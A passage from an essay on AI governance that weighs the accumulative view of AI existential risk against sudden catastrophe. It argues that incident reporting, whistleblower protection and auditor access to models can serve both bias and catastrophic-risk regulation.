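Societies often correct gradual harms because they have time to notice them, as the Dutch eventually did with the benefits scandal. Countries have also recovered from world wars and pandemics. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore needs a reason to think AI would also damage the means of recovery, such as a free press and working courts. Mass surveillance and convincing fakes could plausibly do that, but this is still conjecture.

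The view is also hard to test. Auditors struggle to determine whether a single model is dangerous, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how close a society is to collapse. Without such a measure, an advocate can describe almost any problem with AI as a step towards extinction, which doesn't help a government decide what to do first.

Preventing gradual harm would not necessarily prevent a sudden disaster, either. Making a hiring program fair, for example, does not stop someone from using a different model to design a virus. Swoboda and colleagues examine the related argument that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so it is enough to address those failings. They reply that several research teams could each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If we call that a human failing too, the argument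 becomes true of every technology and is no help in deciding what to do.

There is also a moral objection to protecting people from bias only to reduce existential risk. A woman who loses a job because of a biased program has a complaint whether or not her case brings society closer to collapse. If officials protected her only for that reason, they could stop once they estimated that hiring bias contributed little to the risk.

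### Tools that both sides need

Even people who reject the accumulative view can support some of the same laws, because they often want information from the same companies. The experts in the Delphi study gave developers of general-purpose models high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks.

Incident reporting is one example. The AI Act has a single definition of a serious incident for both kinds of harm, so one office can receive all the reports. The American frontier laws cover only incidents linked to catastrophic risk. Legislators could add large-scale discrimination to those laws without building a second reporting system, though the office receiving the reports would need staff who could understand them.

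Employees also need protection whatever danger they report. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from warning authorities about risks. Such an agreement could stop an employee from reporting racial bias as easily as a dangerous capability. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but an employee who reported only that a model ranked Black applicants lower would have to rely on other laws.

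Auditors who check for bias and auditors who check for catastrophic risk both need access to models, test results and logs that developers prefer to keep private. A right of access could serve both, but their work requires different skills. A regulator that can afford only one more specialist has to choose between a statistician who can find bias and a virologist who can judge a laboratory test. The two concerns do compete for money in that case, and legislators can reduce the competition by funding both.
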